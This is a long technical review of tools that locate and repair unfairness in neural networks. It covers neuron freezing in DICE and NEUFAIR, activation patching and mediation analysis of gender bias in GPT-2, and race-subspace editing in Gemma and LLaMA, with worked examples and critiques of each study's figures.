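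## Does switching neurons on or off make a network fairer?

CARE freezes each hidden neuron at a single value. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, by Verya Monjezi and colleagues, presents a tool called DICE that freezes each neuron twice, once at an active value and once at or near zero, and compares the results. DICE then recommends leaving one neuron permanently on or off. This repair needs no retraining or search for new weights. Choosing the neuron and applying the change took 9 to 26 minutes per network.

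### Discrimination measured in bits

The flip rate counts a person once, however many different outputs the network would give to versions of that person with other protected attributes. DICE measures how much the output depends on those attributes in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For each person, it works as follows:

1. Copy the record once for each of the m possible combinations of protected attributes.
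2. Run all the copies through the network, and put nearly equal outputs in the same cluster.
3. Count the clusters, k, and the number of copies in each, n₁ to nₖ.

There are two versions of the measure:

Shannon version = log₂(m) − the sum over clusters of (nᵢ/m) × log₂(nᵢ)

min-entropy version = log₂(k)

Monjezi and colleagues illustrate these with four imaginary people. There are two sexes, two races and four age groups, so each person has 16 copies and the maximum is 4 bits. One person's copies fall into five clusters, with 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 copies. The Shannon version gives

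4 − (8/16 × 3 + 4/16 × 2 + 2/16 × 1 + 0 + 0) = 4 − 2.125 = 1.875 bits

and the min-entropy version gives log₂(5) = 2.3 bits. Another person's copies fall into four clusters of four, one for each age group, which is 2 bits by either version. Which of the two people suffers more discrimination therefore depends on the version. Monjezi and colleagues use min-entropy to rank cases, because they consider the five-cluster pattern more subtle and more significant.

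Neither version measures how far apart the outputs are. Suppose a network gives a person eight different probabilities of approval, all between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on their sex, race and age. That person would be approved in every case but gets 3 bits. Someone with a probability of 0.9 as a man and 0.1 as a woman gets only 1 bit, although their sex decides the outcome. A developer who dealt with the cases with the most bits first would wrongly put the first person ahead of the second.

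### What DICE found in ten networks

DICE searches for severe cases by taking two copies of a record from the largest cluster and changing their unprotected entries in a direction on which the gradients for both copies agree, which tends to split the cluster. In 15 minutes on a census network, it found about 79,000 records for which changing sex changed the decision. Three earlier tools found between 10,400 and 21,600.

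The ten networks had six layers each and predicted outcomes such as income, reoffending and exam results. The census network used the most protected information, 4.05 bits out of a possible 5.3. The limit is 5.3 because DICE treats outputs within 0.025 of each other as equal, so it can distinguish at most 40 of the 90 combinations of sex, race and age. The 4.05 bits seem to be an average over the cases the search generated, since a few cases reached 5.3. The figure could be much lower for real applicants, because the search looks for the worst cases.

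To choose a neuron, DICE first picks the layer where sensitivity to the protected attributes grows the most. Within that layer it calculates, for each neuron h,

on-off contrast = E[k | do(h = on)] − E[k | do(h = off)]

The "on" and "off" values come from the neuron's recorded outputs, and DICE uses only those that change the network's accuracy by at most five percentage points. A positive contrast means the network distinguishes more finely between protected groups when the neuron is on, so the developer should switch it off. If the contrast is negative, the developer should leave it on.

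The table shows how each recommended change affects the number of clusters. A dash means DICE found no neuron worth switching off.

| Network | Layer chosen | Fewer clusters, neuron on | Accuracy lost (points) | Fewer clusters, neuron off | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 | 18% | 3.2 | 20% | 3.2 |
| COMPAS | 2 | 49% | 0.5 | – | – |
| German Credit | 5 | 30% | 4.4 | 9% | 0.8 |
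| Credit card default | 2 | 5% | 0.1 | 17% | 0.5 |
| Heart disease | 4 | 5% | 4.4 | – | – |
| Bank Marketing | 3 | 47% | 3.0 | 27% | 2.2 |
| Diabetes | 2 | 7% | 2.8 | 25% | 3.7 |
| Student exams | 2 | 64% | 2.0 | 10% | 3.0 |
| Medical spending, 1st survey | 2 | 26% | 3.2 | – | – |
| Medical spending, 2nd survey | 2 | 15% | 1.0 | 6% | 0.7 |

Changing one neuron reduced the number of clusters by about 5% to 64%, and accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. The reductions are smaller when measured in bits. In the census network, switching one neuron off cut the average from 22.7 clusters to 18.2, which is 20% fewer clusters but only about 7% fewer bits. The German Credit and student networks were 100% accurate before the change, so they may have memorised the test records, as CARE's credit network may have.

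### Why the contrast is zero on the loan network

We can apply the on-off contrast to the bank's raw score, with gender as the only protected attribute. In the untouched network, each applicant from the rich neighbourhood has two clusters, because the applicant's male copy scores one point more than the female copy. Each applicant from the poor neighbourhood has one cluster.

With h1 frozen at either 0 or 1, gender no longer affects anyone's score, so everyone has one cluster and the contrast is zero. With h2 frozen at either value, gender still adds a full point in the rich neighbourhood, so the number of clusters is the same in both states and the contrast is again zero. DICE therefore could not distinguish h1, which carries all of gender's influence, from h2, which carries none.

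This happens because DICE freezes the neuron in both halves of the comparison, so the neuron can't respond to gender in either half. Only the constant it passes on differs. The bank's score is a simple sum, so changing that constant moves the man's and the woman's scores by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The comparison can detect a neuron only if the neuron's level changes how much of gender's effect passes through the rest of the network.

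Deeper networks do have such interactions, because a neuron can push others in later layers above or below zero. DICE's networks also convert their final scores into probabilities, which creates a misleading interaction. Suppose the bank did this with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)). For a younger applicant from the rich neighbourhood with h2 frozen at 0, changing "woman" to "man" would raise the probability from 0.27 to 0.50. If some other neuron added five points to everyone's score, the same change would raise it from 0.982 to 0.993. DICE would put those two outputs in one cluster and treat the neuron as having removed the discrimination, when it had only pushed everyone's probability towards 1. The accuracy limit guards against extreme cases. However, Monjezi and colleagues don't report approval rates before and after the changes, so a developer can't tell how much of the improvement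 came from this effect.

The accuracy limit can exclude neurons that contribute heavily to unfairness. If the bank's past decisions count as correct, freezing h1 at 0 lowers accuracy by 20 points, because younger men from the rich neighbourhood lose their loans. Freezing it at 1 approves everyone and lowers accuracy by 55 points. DICE would therefore exclude h1. A neuron that contributes heavily to unfairness will often be important for accuracy too, especially if accuracy is measured against unfair decisions.

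The contrast also predicts the repair's effect poorly, because the repair replaces a working neuron with a frozen one, while the contrast compares a neuron frozen on with the same neuron frozen off. For the chosen neuron in the German Credit network, the contrast was 5%, but switching the neuron on removed 30% of the clusters. Switching it off would presumably have removed about a quarter of them, so most of the improvement came from freezing the neuron in either state. In the heart disease network, the contrast was 12%, but the repair removed only 5% of the clusters.

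### Does the layer show whether data or training is to blame?

Monjezi and colleagues suggest that the chosen layer indicates where the discrimination came from. They take a cause at the input layer as a sign of discrimination in the training data. If the cause is at an inner layer, they suspect the training process and look for neurons to change. The distinction would be useful because a developer who blamed the training process would keep the data and retrain the network.

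DICE chose the second layer in seven of the ten networks and the third, fourth and fifth in one each. By this reasoning, training was at fault every time. But the printed rule could not have reached any other conclusion. For each layer i, it takes the largest difference δᵢ between the layer's outputs for two copies of the same record, and calculates

growth = (δᵢ − largest earlier δ) / (largest earlier δ + 0.0000001)

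The printed rule sets δ to zero for the input layer, so that layer can never be selected. The first hidden layer should then be selected almost every time, because the formula divides its δ by 0.0000001. It was never selected in the experiments, so the program presumably starts from a different layer than the printed rule does.

The rule also depends on the scale of the neurons' outputs, which can change without affecting any decision. The bank could double h1's output, making it max(0, 2G + 2N − 2), and halve its weight in the score. Every applicant would get the same score, but the hidden layer's sensitivity to gender would double. In a network with several layers, such a change could lead the rule to identify a different layer as responsible for the unfairness.

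Even a perfect rule for locating a layer would not show whether discrimination comes from the data, because inner layers learn their weights from the data. If loan officers had always favoured men from the rich neighbourhood and the bank had trained its network on their decisions, the discrimination would come from the data, even though the network would carry it in the inner neuron h1.

Training networks on data with a known amount of bias would be a better test. Urban and colleagues did this with credit records, and their networks still depended on age in part of the input space even when the credit ratings did not. This is much stronger evidence of a problem with training than a layer's position is.

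### Rare paths and selective retraining

Other tools choose neurons without an on-off comparison. Gao, Zhai and colleagues (2022) built *FairNeuron* to find paths through the network that they think carry unfair influence. For each training record, the tool starts at the output and works backwards, keeping the connections that contribute most to each neuron's value. It then counts how many records use each path. Paths much rarer than the most common one are called "conflict paths", and the records that use them are called "biased samples".

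In one example, 40 records follow four paths, with 25, 10, 3 and 2 records on each. If the cut-off is 30% of the number on the most common path, or 7.5 records, the last two paths are conflict paths and their five records are biased samples. The tool retrains the network normally on the other 35 records and with dropout on these five. Dropout silences randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network relies less on any one of them.

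The rule for finding conflict paths never uses the protected attribute. Gao and colleagues argue that unfair paths must be rare because the network would otherwise be inaccurate, but this doesn't follow if the recorded outcomes are unfair. For example, the network reproduces the bank's past decisions perfectly even though the neuron h1 is active for 40% of applicants. A rare path could also be unrelated to gender, such as one activated by an applicant's unusual job.

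Gao and colleagues tested the tool on census, COMPAS and German Credit data. On the census data, the group gap fell from 0.079 to 0.020, while accuracy fell by 0.7 points. On German Credit the gap hardly changed (0.048 to 0.047), which they attribute to the small dataset of 600 records. On COMPAS it fell from 0.341 to 0.013, while accuracy rose from 62.1% to 79.9%. Such a large rise suggests the original network was poorly trained, so some of the gain in fairness may come from better training.

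Li, Cao and colleagues, in *RUNNER* (2024), criticise the retraining step because dropout can silence the unfair neurons, which then don't learn from the biased samples. They score each neuron directly by how much the group gap changes without it:

importance = (gap − gap with the neuron removed)²

The gap here is the difference between the groups' average outputs, which is 1.10 for the bank's score. It falls to 0.30 without h1 and to 0.80 without h2. Squaring these changes gives h1 a score of 0.64 and h2 a score of 0.09. The formula ranks the right neuron first because it compares a frozen neuron with a working one. But squaring removes the sign, so a neuron that narrows the gap can score as high as one that widens it.

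To save time, Li and colleagues' tool estimates the scores from gradients instead of removing every neuron. It then retrains the network with a penalty for any difference in how the chosen neurons respond to the two groups. They report fairness improvements of up to 79.3% and an average time of about 30 seconds, compared with 342 seconds for existing methods.

### Switching off a group of neurons

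A developer might need to switch off several neurons together, because the effect of one can depend on the others. *NEUFAIR* (Dasu, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) searches for such a group directly instead of scoring individual neurons. It uses a method called simulated annealing, which starts with a random group, adds or removes one neuron at a time, and measures the result. The search always accepts an improvement. To avoid getting stuck early, it also sometimes accepts a worse group, but less often as it goes on.

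The search minimises the equalised odds difference. To calculate it, we compare how often men and women get a favourable prediction, first among people whose recorded outcome was favourable and then among the rest, and take the larger of the two differences. The search also heavily penalises changes that lower the network's F1 score below 98% of its original value. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct favourable predictions, FP the number of wrong favourable ones, and FN the number of wrong unfavourable ones.

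The table gives the equalised odds difference on new records, in percentage points, averaged over ten networks per row. The middle column shows the result of switching off the neuron that affects fairness most.

| Data and protected attribute | Original | One neuron off | Group of neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | 11.6 | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| Census income, race | 8.3 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| COMPAS, sex | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
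| COMPAS, race | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 14.7 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| Credit card default, sex | 9.0 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Medical spending, race | 20.6 | 19.2 | 8.4 |

Switching off a group of neurons reduced the difference in every case except COMPAS and sex, usually by much more than switching off one neuron. Dasu and colleagues underrate DICE when they describe the middle column as the best it could achieve, because they only tried switching neurons off. In seven of DICE's ten networks, switching a neuron on gave the larger reduction or the only one.

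Accuracy rose on the last three datasets in the table. Dasu and colleagues explain that the altered networks made more unfavourable predictions, which are usually right when most recorded outcomes are unfavourable. These extra unfavourable predictions may also account for some of the gain in fairness. If a network rejects more people from both groups, both approval rates move towards zero, and the difference between them can shrink without anyone being better off.

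The measure is also reliable only if the recorded outcomes are fair. The bank's network reproduces every past decision, so its equalised odds difference is zero. A search guided by this measure would find nothing to repair, even though the network approves 80% of men and 10% of women.

### Choosing weights by their effect on each group

*FairFLRep*, by Moses Openja and colleagues, describes a tool that adjusts individual weights in the last layer. For each weight, the tool calculates the gradient loss, which is the rate at which the network's error changes with the weight, and the forward impact, which is the weight's share of influence on the output. It calculates both separately for the disadvantaged and the favoured group, and prioritises weights linked to errors about the disadvantaged group.

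The priority given to each group's errors depends on the network's error rates. In one example, a network that predicts gender misclassifies three of five women and one of five men, so the women's errors count three times as much. The tool then selects every weight that no other weight beats on both figures, and searches for new values for those weights with particle swarm optimisation, as CARE does.

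Openja and colleagues tested the tool on four sets of face photographs and four tabular datasets, covering exam results, reoffending, income and medical spending. On most of the tabular data, it was the fairest method they compared. For predicting gender from photographs, they made 32 comparisons with Arachne, an existing repair tool for correcting errors. The new tool was fairer in 29 of them, but less accurate in 19.

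To test the choice of weights separately, Openja and colleagues combined Arachne's rule for choosing weights with their own method of adjusting them. Across the same 32 comparisons, their own rule produced a fairer network than Arachne's in 7, and there was no meaningful difference in 23. Most of the advantage over Arachne therefore came from searching for weight values that make the network fairer, and much less came from choosing which weights to change.

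### Are the chosen neurons better than random ones?

If changing almost any neuron makes a network fairer, an improvement after changing the chosen ones is weak evidence of where the unfairness was. When Sun and colleagues compared CARE with changing randomly chosen neurons, the random changes reduced unfairness more but also lowered accuracy far more. The experiments with DICE, FairNeuron and FairFLRep include no comparison with random neurons or weights.

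Gao and colleagues compared their biased samples with the same number of randomly chosen training records. With the biased samples, the group gap was 0.013, against 0.325 with the random ones, and accuracy was five points higher. This is good evidence that the choice of records mattered, but not evidence about neurons, because the tool uses the paths only to select records and then switches neurons off at random.

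Dasu and colleagues come closest to comparing a search with a random choice of neurons. They built five small census networks with 32 hidden neurons each and tested every group of four to nine neurons, about 43 million groups per network, which took 60 hours. In each network, between 93% and 99.8% of the groups lowered the F1 score below the limit, so a group picked at random would almost certainly have damaged the network. An hour of simulated annealing came within 0.1 percentage points of the best possible group, which is clearly better than chance. But Dasu and colleagues don't report how fair the network was with a typical group that stayed within the limit, so the search's advantage could still come more from avoiding damage than from finding unfair neurons.

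Trying many groups and keeping the best also exaggerates the benefit. On the Bank Marketing data, the equalised odds difference was 0.9 points on the records used for the search but 7.3 on new ones. DICE picks the best neuron from a layer of up to 32, so it could have the same problem on a smaller scale. It already freezes each neuron in the layer to rank them, so it could easily report the average neuron's result beside the best one's, both measured on new records.

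## How does bias travel through the parts of a language model?

The repair tools for tabular networks can compare a record with a copy in which only the gender entry differs. A language model takes in text, which has no gender entry, and outputs a probability for every possible next word. The text may indicate gender through a name, a pronoun or a word such as "waitress", or it may not state a gender at all, as in "The nurse said that". Researchers therefore write pairs of prompts that differ in one gendered word, run the model on both, and treat the difference in output as the effect of gender.

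*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used such pairs to trace gender bias to individual parts of a model. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, credits this work with popularizing causal experiments on the insides of networks.

Vig and colleagues traced bias through neurons and attention heads. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, which it recalculates in every layer. They call each of these numbers a neuron. An attention head sets how much information each word takes from the words before it.

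### From "nurse" to "man"

For a prompt u, the bias measure is a ratio of two probabilities:

y(u) = p(anti-stereotypical word | u) / p(stereotypical word | u)

After "The nurse said that", the model in the worked example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio was 0.14. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio was 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

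total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

For a profession that people associate with men, such as doctor, the replacement is "woman" and "she" goes on top of the ratio.

The second prompt drops the profession as well as changing the gender. A model should also prefer "he" after "man", so if it had no preference at all about nurses, the total effect would still be 13.1 / 1 − 1 = 12.1. A total effect above zero can therefore come from ordinary English grammar, whereas a flip rate above zero always means that the protected attribute changed a decision.

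A second kind of prompt avoids this problem by changing only a pronoun. One example begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and has two possible continuations. "Was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that she is the farmer. The bias measure is the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring", and the experiment changes "she" to "he". If the model links both pronouns to both jobs equally, the ratio stays the same and the total effect is zero.

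To divide the total effect, let z be a neuron, a head or a group of them. Write y(man, z(nurse)) for the ratio when the model reads "man" but z has the value it has for "nurse". Then

direct effect = y(man, z(nurse)) / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, z(man)) / y(nurse) − 1

with both averaged over all the prompts. These are the definitions that split the bank's gap between gender and neighbourhood, with a part of the network in place of the neighbourhood and a proportional change in place of a difference. The indirect effect measures how far the model moves towards "he" when it still reads "nurse" but one part behaves as if the word were "man".

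### Does bias grow with the model?

Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence openings with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, which they call the Professions dataset. They took the pronoun prompts from two existing collections, Winobias and Winogender. Their main subject was GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that comes in several sizes, all small by today's standards. These are the total effects:

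| Model | Weights (millions) | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 117 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 82 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 extra large | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

The effect mostly grew with model size on the pronoun prompts, levelling off among the larger models. It showed no steady trend on the Professions prompts, although the largest model had by far the largest effect. Vig and colleagues suggest that bigger models imitate their training text more closely, including its biases.

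The pronoun figures exclude every prompt with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. For GPT-2 small, this filter kept 87 of the 160 Winobias prompts and raised the effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The larger models still had larger effects without the filter, but the table overstates how biased they were on a typical prompt.

Vig and colleagues conclude that training causes the bias, because the effects in an untrained model were tiny. This comparison is weak for the Professions prompts, because an untrained model hasn't learned that "man" goes with "he" either. Better evidence is that the logarithm of the total effect had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.45 with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is, so the models responded to the stereotypes to some extent.

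Vig and colleagues may have swapped the labels on one result. They report much larger effects for professions associated with women than for those associated with men, 255 against 89 in the largest model. But their list has 130 male-associated professions and 29 female-associated ones, so the overall average should be about 120. They report 225, which is almost exactly the average with the two labels swapped.

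### A few heads and neurons

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Vig and colleagues replaced the values of groups of heads with those from the other prompt and measured the indirect effect. On Winobias, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144, and the first six heads their search picked were all in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the network. In one example, the strongest head linked the pronoun to the stereotypical person, while another head linked it to the other person.

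On the Professions prompts, about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as all of them together. More than half of these were in the embedding layer, which turns each word into numbers, or in the layer after it.

Many of the other heads and neurons reduce the effect, so a small group can match the total while the rest partly cancel one another. The experiment also favours early neurons, because it changes neurons only at the position of the profession. Replacing all the embedding numbers for "nurse" with those for "man" is in effect the same as changing the word in the input. A change in a later layer comes after information from "nurse" has already moved to the positions of other words.

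The separate effects of the heads added up to within about 11% of their joint effect. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of the neurons added up to 4.0, but changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy. Some of it comes from measuring effects with a ratio. Two neurons that each double the ratio have an effect of 1 apiece, but together they quadruple it, which is an effect of 3. On a single prompt, many small effects that sum to 4.0 could compound to a joint effect of at most e⁴ − 1, or about 54. Using a ratio could explain a good part of the difference, though perhaps not all.

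For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, so there was little interaction of the kind that made up 0.30 of the bank's gap. In every model except the distilled one, the indirect effect exceeded the direct one when Vig and colleagues changed all the heads together, so most of the effect of swapping a pronoun passed through attention.

Transformer-XL and XLNet, which predict one word at a time like GPT-2, gave similar results for attention heads. In BERT, which fills in gaps in a text, the way the researchers scored continuations of several words affected whether a few heads dominated.

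### The same test after debiasing

In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small after two attempts to reduce its bias. One was counterfactual data augmentation, which trains the model on sentences with the genders swapped, so that "her study" becomes "his study". The other was extra dropout during training. They also fine-tuned versions of the model to detect toxic comments.

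| Version of GPT-2 small | Total effect |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.87 |
| Data augmentation | 2.05 |
| Dropout | 1.86 |
| Toxicity training only | 0.12 |
| Data augmentation, then toxicity training | 0.12 |
| Dropout, then toxicity training | 0.09 |

The two debiasing methods reduced the effect by about a third, and toxicity training removed nearly all of it, leaving 0.12. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that toxicity training may act as further debiasing. But even an unbiased model would react strongly to the word "man", so an effect this close to zero may mean that the model has partly forgotten which pronoun goes with which noun. Vig and colleagues also measured an effect of 0.12 in an untrained network.

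The original model's score is also far below the 112 that Vig and colleagues measured for a model of the same type, using the same professions but more sentence openings. The score is lower than both the average for male-associated professions (3.96) and the average for female-associated ones (30.23), which is impossible for an ordinary average over the same prompts. The ranking of the model versions is probably more reliable than their scores.

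The result for dropout was different on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to its opposite. A score of 50% is neutral. Data augmentation lowered the score from 56.9% to 55.0%, but dropout raised it to 57.6%.

The strongest neuron effects were in the first two layers, including the embedding layer, and toxicity training changed those layers most. Jeoung and Diesner recommend that future work focus on them. But the test favours early neurons by design, so these results are weak evidence that the bias originates in those neurons.

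Counting layers from 0, the leading heads were in layer 0 in the original model, in layers 1 and 5 after data augmentation, and in layer 10 after toxicity training. A developer therefore can't reuse a list of biased heads after retraining a model.

Studies disagree about the leading heads even for the original model. Vig and colleagues found them in layers 4 and 5, using the same type of model and the same prompts. Jeoung and Diesner's printed formula for heads has the stereotypical continuation in the numerator instead of the denominator, which could account for some of the disagreement. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes later work that found the biased heads in the last four layers of GPT-2, the last third of GPT-J and Llama, and the last layer of BERT.

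The choice of prompts may matter more than the choice of method. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) compared three ways of finding the parts of GPT-2 small responsible for gender bias, including mediation analysis. The three sets of parts overlapped significantly, but the results were sensitive to the choice of dataset.

### Activation patching

Researchers now use the same experiment for many behaviours besides bias, usually under the name activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it in six steps:

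1. Choose two prompts that differ in one important respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Choose a part of the model.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, the source, and save the part's value.
4. Run the model on the second prompt, the destination, but overwrite the part's value with the saved one.
5. Measure how far the output has moved, in this case from "Rome" towards "Paris".
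6. Repeat this for every part of interest.

The indirect effect of Vig and colleagues is a case of this, with the "man" prompt as the source and the "nurse" prompt as the destination. Mueller and colleagues give a general formula:

indirect effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is any measure of the output on the input x, z₁ is the part's normal value, and z₂ is its replacement. The normal run comes first in the subtraction, so the sign is the reverse of the one above. The replacement can be the part's value on another input, its average over many inputs, or zero, which silences the part.

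Taking the replacement value from another input lets the researcher choose what to trace. A model that reads "The Colosseum is in" has to handle the English language, a statement about a place, and the particular landmark. Silencing a part of the model can disturb any of these. The researcher can find the parts that carry the landmark by patching from the Louvre prompt, and the parts that carry the language by patching from an Italian version of the sentence.

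The method does not require text. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, patched a network that recognises sounds. They saved the network's internal values from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and copied them, one layer at a time, into a run on a recording of rain. Copying a component in any of the first three layers was enough to change the answer to "vacuum cleaner". *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses layer-by-layer replacement to study gender bias in models that handle both pictures and text.

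The direction of copying matters too. Suppose a model gives the right answer only if parts A and B both have the right values. Copying A's value from a successful run into a failed one doesn't fix the answer, because B is still wrong. Copying A's value from the failed run into the successful one makes the answer wrong, which shows that A is necessary. If either part is enough alone, only copying from the successful run into the failed one reveals A's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the two directions as different experiments, one about what is sufficient and the other about what is necessary.

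Patching every part separately takes one run per part and prompt, although gradients offer a quicker estimate. Finding the best group of parts to patch is much harder, because the number of possible groups grows rapidly with the number of parts. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) replace the choice of whether to patch each part with a continuous setting that ranges from the part's own value to the copied one. They adjust all the settings together and gradually push each one to an end of its range.

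On Winogender, they compared this search with taking the heads with the largest individual effects. For the small 2024 model Llama-3.2-1B, patching the top 10% of heads in the simple ranking changed the bias ratio by 45%, and patching the top 40% changed it by only 37%. The search found a worse group than the simple ranking at 10%, but its group at 40% changed the ratio by 245%. Adding up the heads' individual effects would have missed most of the larger group's effect.

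### The patching test on the loan network

We can run the same test on the bank's network, with a man's form as the source and an otherwise identical woman's form as the destination. When both applicants are younger and from the rich neighbourhood, the woman's form gives h1 = 0, h2 = 1 and a score of 0.5, and the man's form gives h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and a score of 1.5. If we copy the man's h1 into the woman's run, her score rises to 1.5 and she gets the loan. If we copy h2 instead, nothing changes, because h2 is 1 in both runs.

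The table shows this for all applicants, whatever their real gender. The bank first enters the same gender on every form and then copies one neuron's value from the run with the other gender.

| Gender on every form | Neuron copied from the other run | Mean score | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | None | 0.5 | 25% |
| Woman | h1 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Woman | h2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Man | None | 1.0 | 50% |
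| Man | h1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Man | h2 | 1.0 | 50% |

Giving women's forms the h1 value from men's forms raises the mean score by 0.5, which is the whole effect of gender. The indirect effect through h1 is 0.5 and the direct effect is zero. For h2, the indirect effect is zero and the direct effect is 0.5. The mean would rise by only 0.2 among the bank's actual women, because 20% of them live in the rich neighbourhood.

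Looking only at the loan decision can miss the effect of h1. An older man from the rich neighbourhood scores 2. If his h1 is replaced with a woman's, his score falls to 1, but he still gets the loan because h2 is enough by itself. It is therefore safer to record the score too.

Freezing the neurons gave h2 the higher unfairness score, even though gender never reaches it. The two tests disagree because freezing measures how much unfairness remains when a neuron stops responding to applicants, while patching measures how much of the difference between a man's and a woman's treatment passes through the neuron. A neuron that has the same value for both forms always has a patching effect of zero, whatever else it does in the network.

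In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl distinguishes controlled from natural direct effects using the example of a patient whose medicine gives him headaches. The patient takes aspirin only when he is on the medicine, and the medicine works only in combination with aspirin. If his doctor fixes his aspirin at one tablet, the medicine has a controlled direct effect on his illness. It has no natural direct effect, because that is measured with aspirin kept at the amount he would take without the medicine, which is none.

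Only the natural direct effect has an indirect counterpart, because holding variables constant can never block the direct path. To measure this indirect effect in a patient, we would have to know how much aspirin he would take on the medicine, then give him that amount without the medicine. We can rarely do that with a patient, but with a network we need only two runs to record the values and a third to copy one of them across.

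The zero for h2 applies only to pairs of forms that differ in gender. Neighbourhood has a mean effect of 1.0 on the score, and patching between forms that differ in neighbourhood shows that half of this effect passes through h1 and half through h2. A developer who patched only between men's and women's forms would therefore miss what h2 adds to the gap between men's and women's average scores.

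## What happens when the parts found in recent language models are changed?

Vig and colleagues copied values between runs of GPT-2 to find which attention heads and neurons carried gender bias. Researchers have since looked for parts of newer models that respond to race, gender or religion, and changed them to try to make the models fairer. The five experiments below differ in how the parts were chosen, so they also test whether the parts that respond most to an attribute are the right ones to change.

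### Race as a direction in a layer

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) studied Google's Gemma 2B Instruct and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, which have 2 and 3 billion weights. Nguyen and Tan asked each model to decide on imaginary applicants for university places and jobs. Each profile gave a name and a few qualifications, such as grades and recommendation letters. Only the name hinted at the applicant's race.

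For each set of qualifications, or profile, they compared the model's decisions for an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name. To calculate the bias score, they counted each yes as 1 and each no as 0, took the standard deviation of the four decisions for each profile, averaged it over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile scores 0 if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma scored 13.54 in admissions, so changing the name changed the decision for 27% to 31% of profiles. It admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names.

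Gemma represents each word as 2,048 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. Race need not have a coordinate of its own. It may instead correspond to a direction that combines many coordinates, or to several directions, which together form a subspace. Nguyen and Tan searched for a subspace that they could swap between applicants:

new values = (target's values outside the subspace) + (source's values inside it)

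Suppose a layer had only two coordinates, and the first encoded race. If the target's values were (2, 5) and the source's were (−1, 3), the swap would give (−1, 5), which combines the source's race with everything else about the target.

To learn the subspace, they repeated these steps for about 2,000 pairs of profiles:

1. Put the source's name on the target's profile and record the model's decision.
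2. Run the target's original profile, but copy in the source's values inside the candidate subspace.
3. Adjust the subspace to bring the second decision closer to the first.

On new pairs, swapping Gemma's subspace gave the same decision as changing the name in up to 85% of admissions cases and 84% of hiring cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best results came from layers 10 and 12 of 18, at the last position in the prompt. LLaMA reached only 74%.

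These figures are good evidence that the subspace carries the information the model uses from a name. It is less certain that this information is only about race. The subspace takes up 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, and a name like Lakesha or Connor also indicates gender, which the training did nothing to exclude.

### Averaging race away

Nguyen and Tan then replaced every applicant's values inside the subspace with the average over many applicants. The table shows the bias scores and the change in the overall acceptance rate.

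| Model and task | Original score | Told not to discriminate | Race averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 | 19.6 (−25 points) | 5.8 (+5 points) |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 | 20.3 (−20 points) | 5.3 (+2 points) |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.2 | 0.9 (+47 points) | 9.6 (+1 point) |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.8 | 1.8 (+30 points) | 37.8 (−13 points) |

The instruction in the middle column, "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion," made Gemma more biased. It made LLaMA accept almost everybody, which gives a low bias score without making the model useful. Several stronger instructions made Gemma reject every applicant.

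Averaging worked much better for Gemma, with bias reductions of 58% and 38%. The name still had some effect, possibly because the edit changes only the last position in the prompt and later layers can still take information from the position of the name. Before the edit, Gemma favoured White names in admissions, but afterwards it admitted 63% of Black applicants and 58% of White ones.

The same edit failed badly on LLaMA's hiring decisions. The share of Asian applicants hired fell from 83% to 20%, while the share of White applicants hired rose from 50% to 85%. LLaMA's preference for Asian over White applicants also reversed in admissions. Nguyen and Tan attribute this to LLaMA's weaker representation of race. A developer who had relied on the model passing the swapping test 74% of the time would have made its hiring much less fair.

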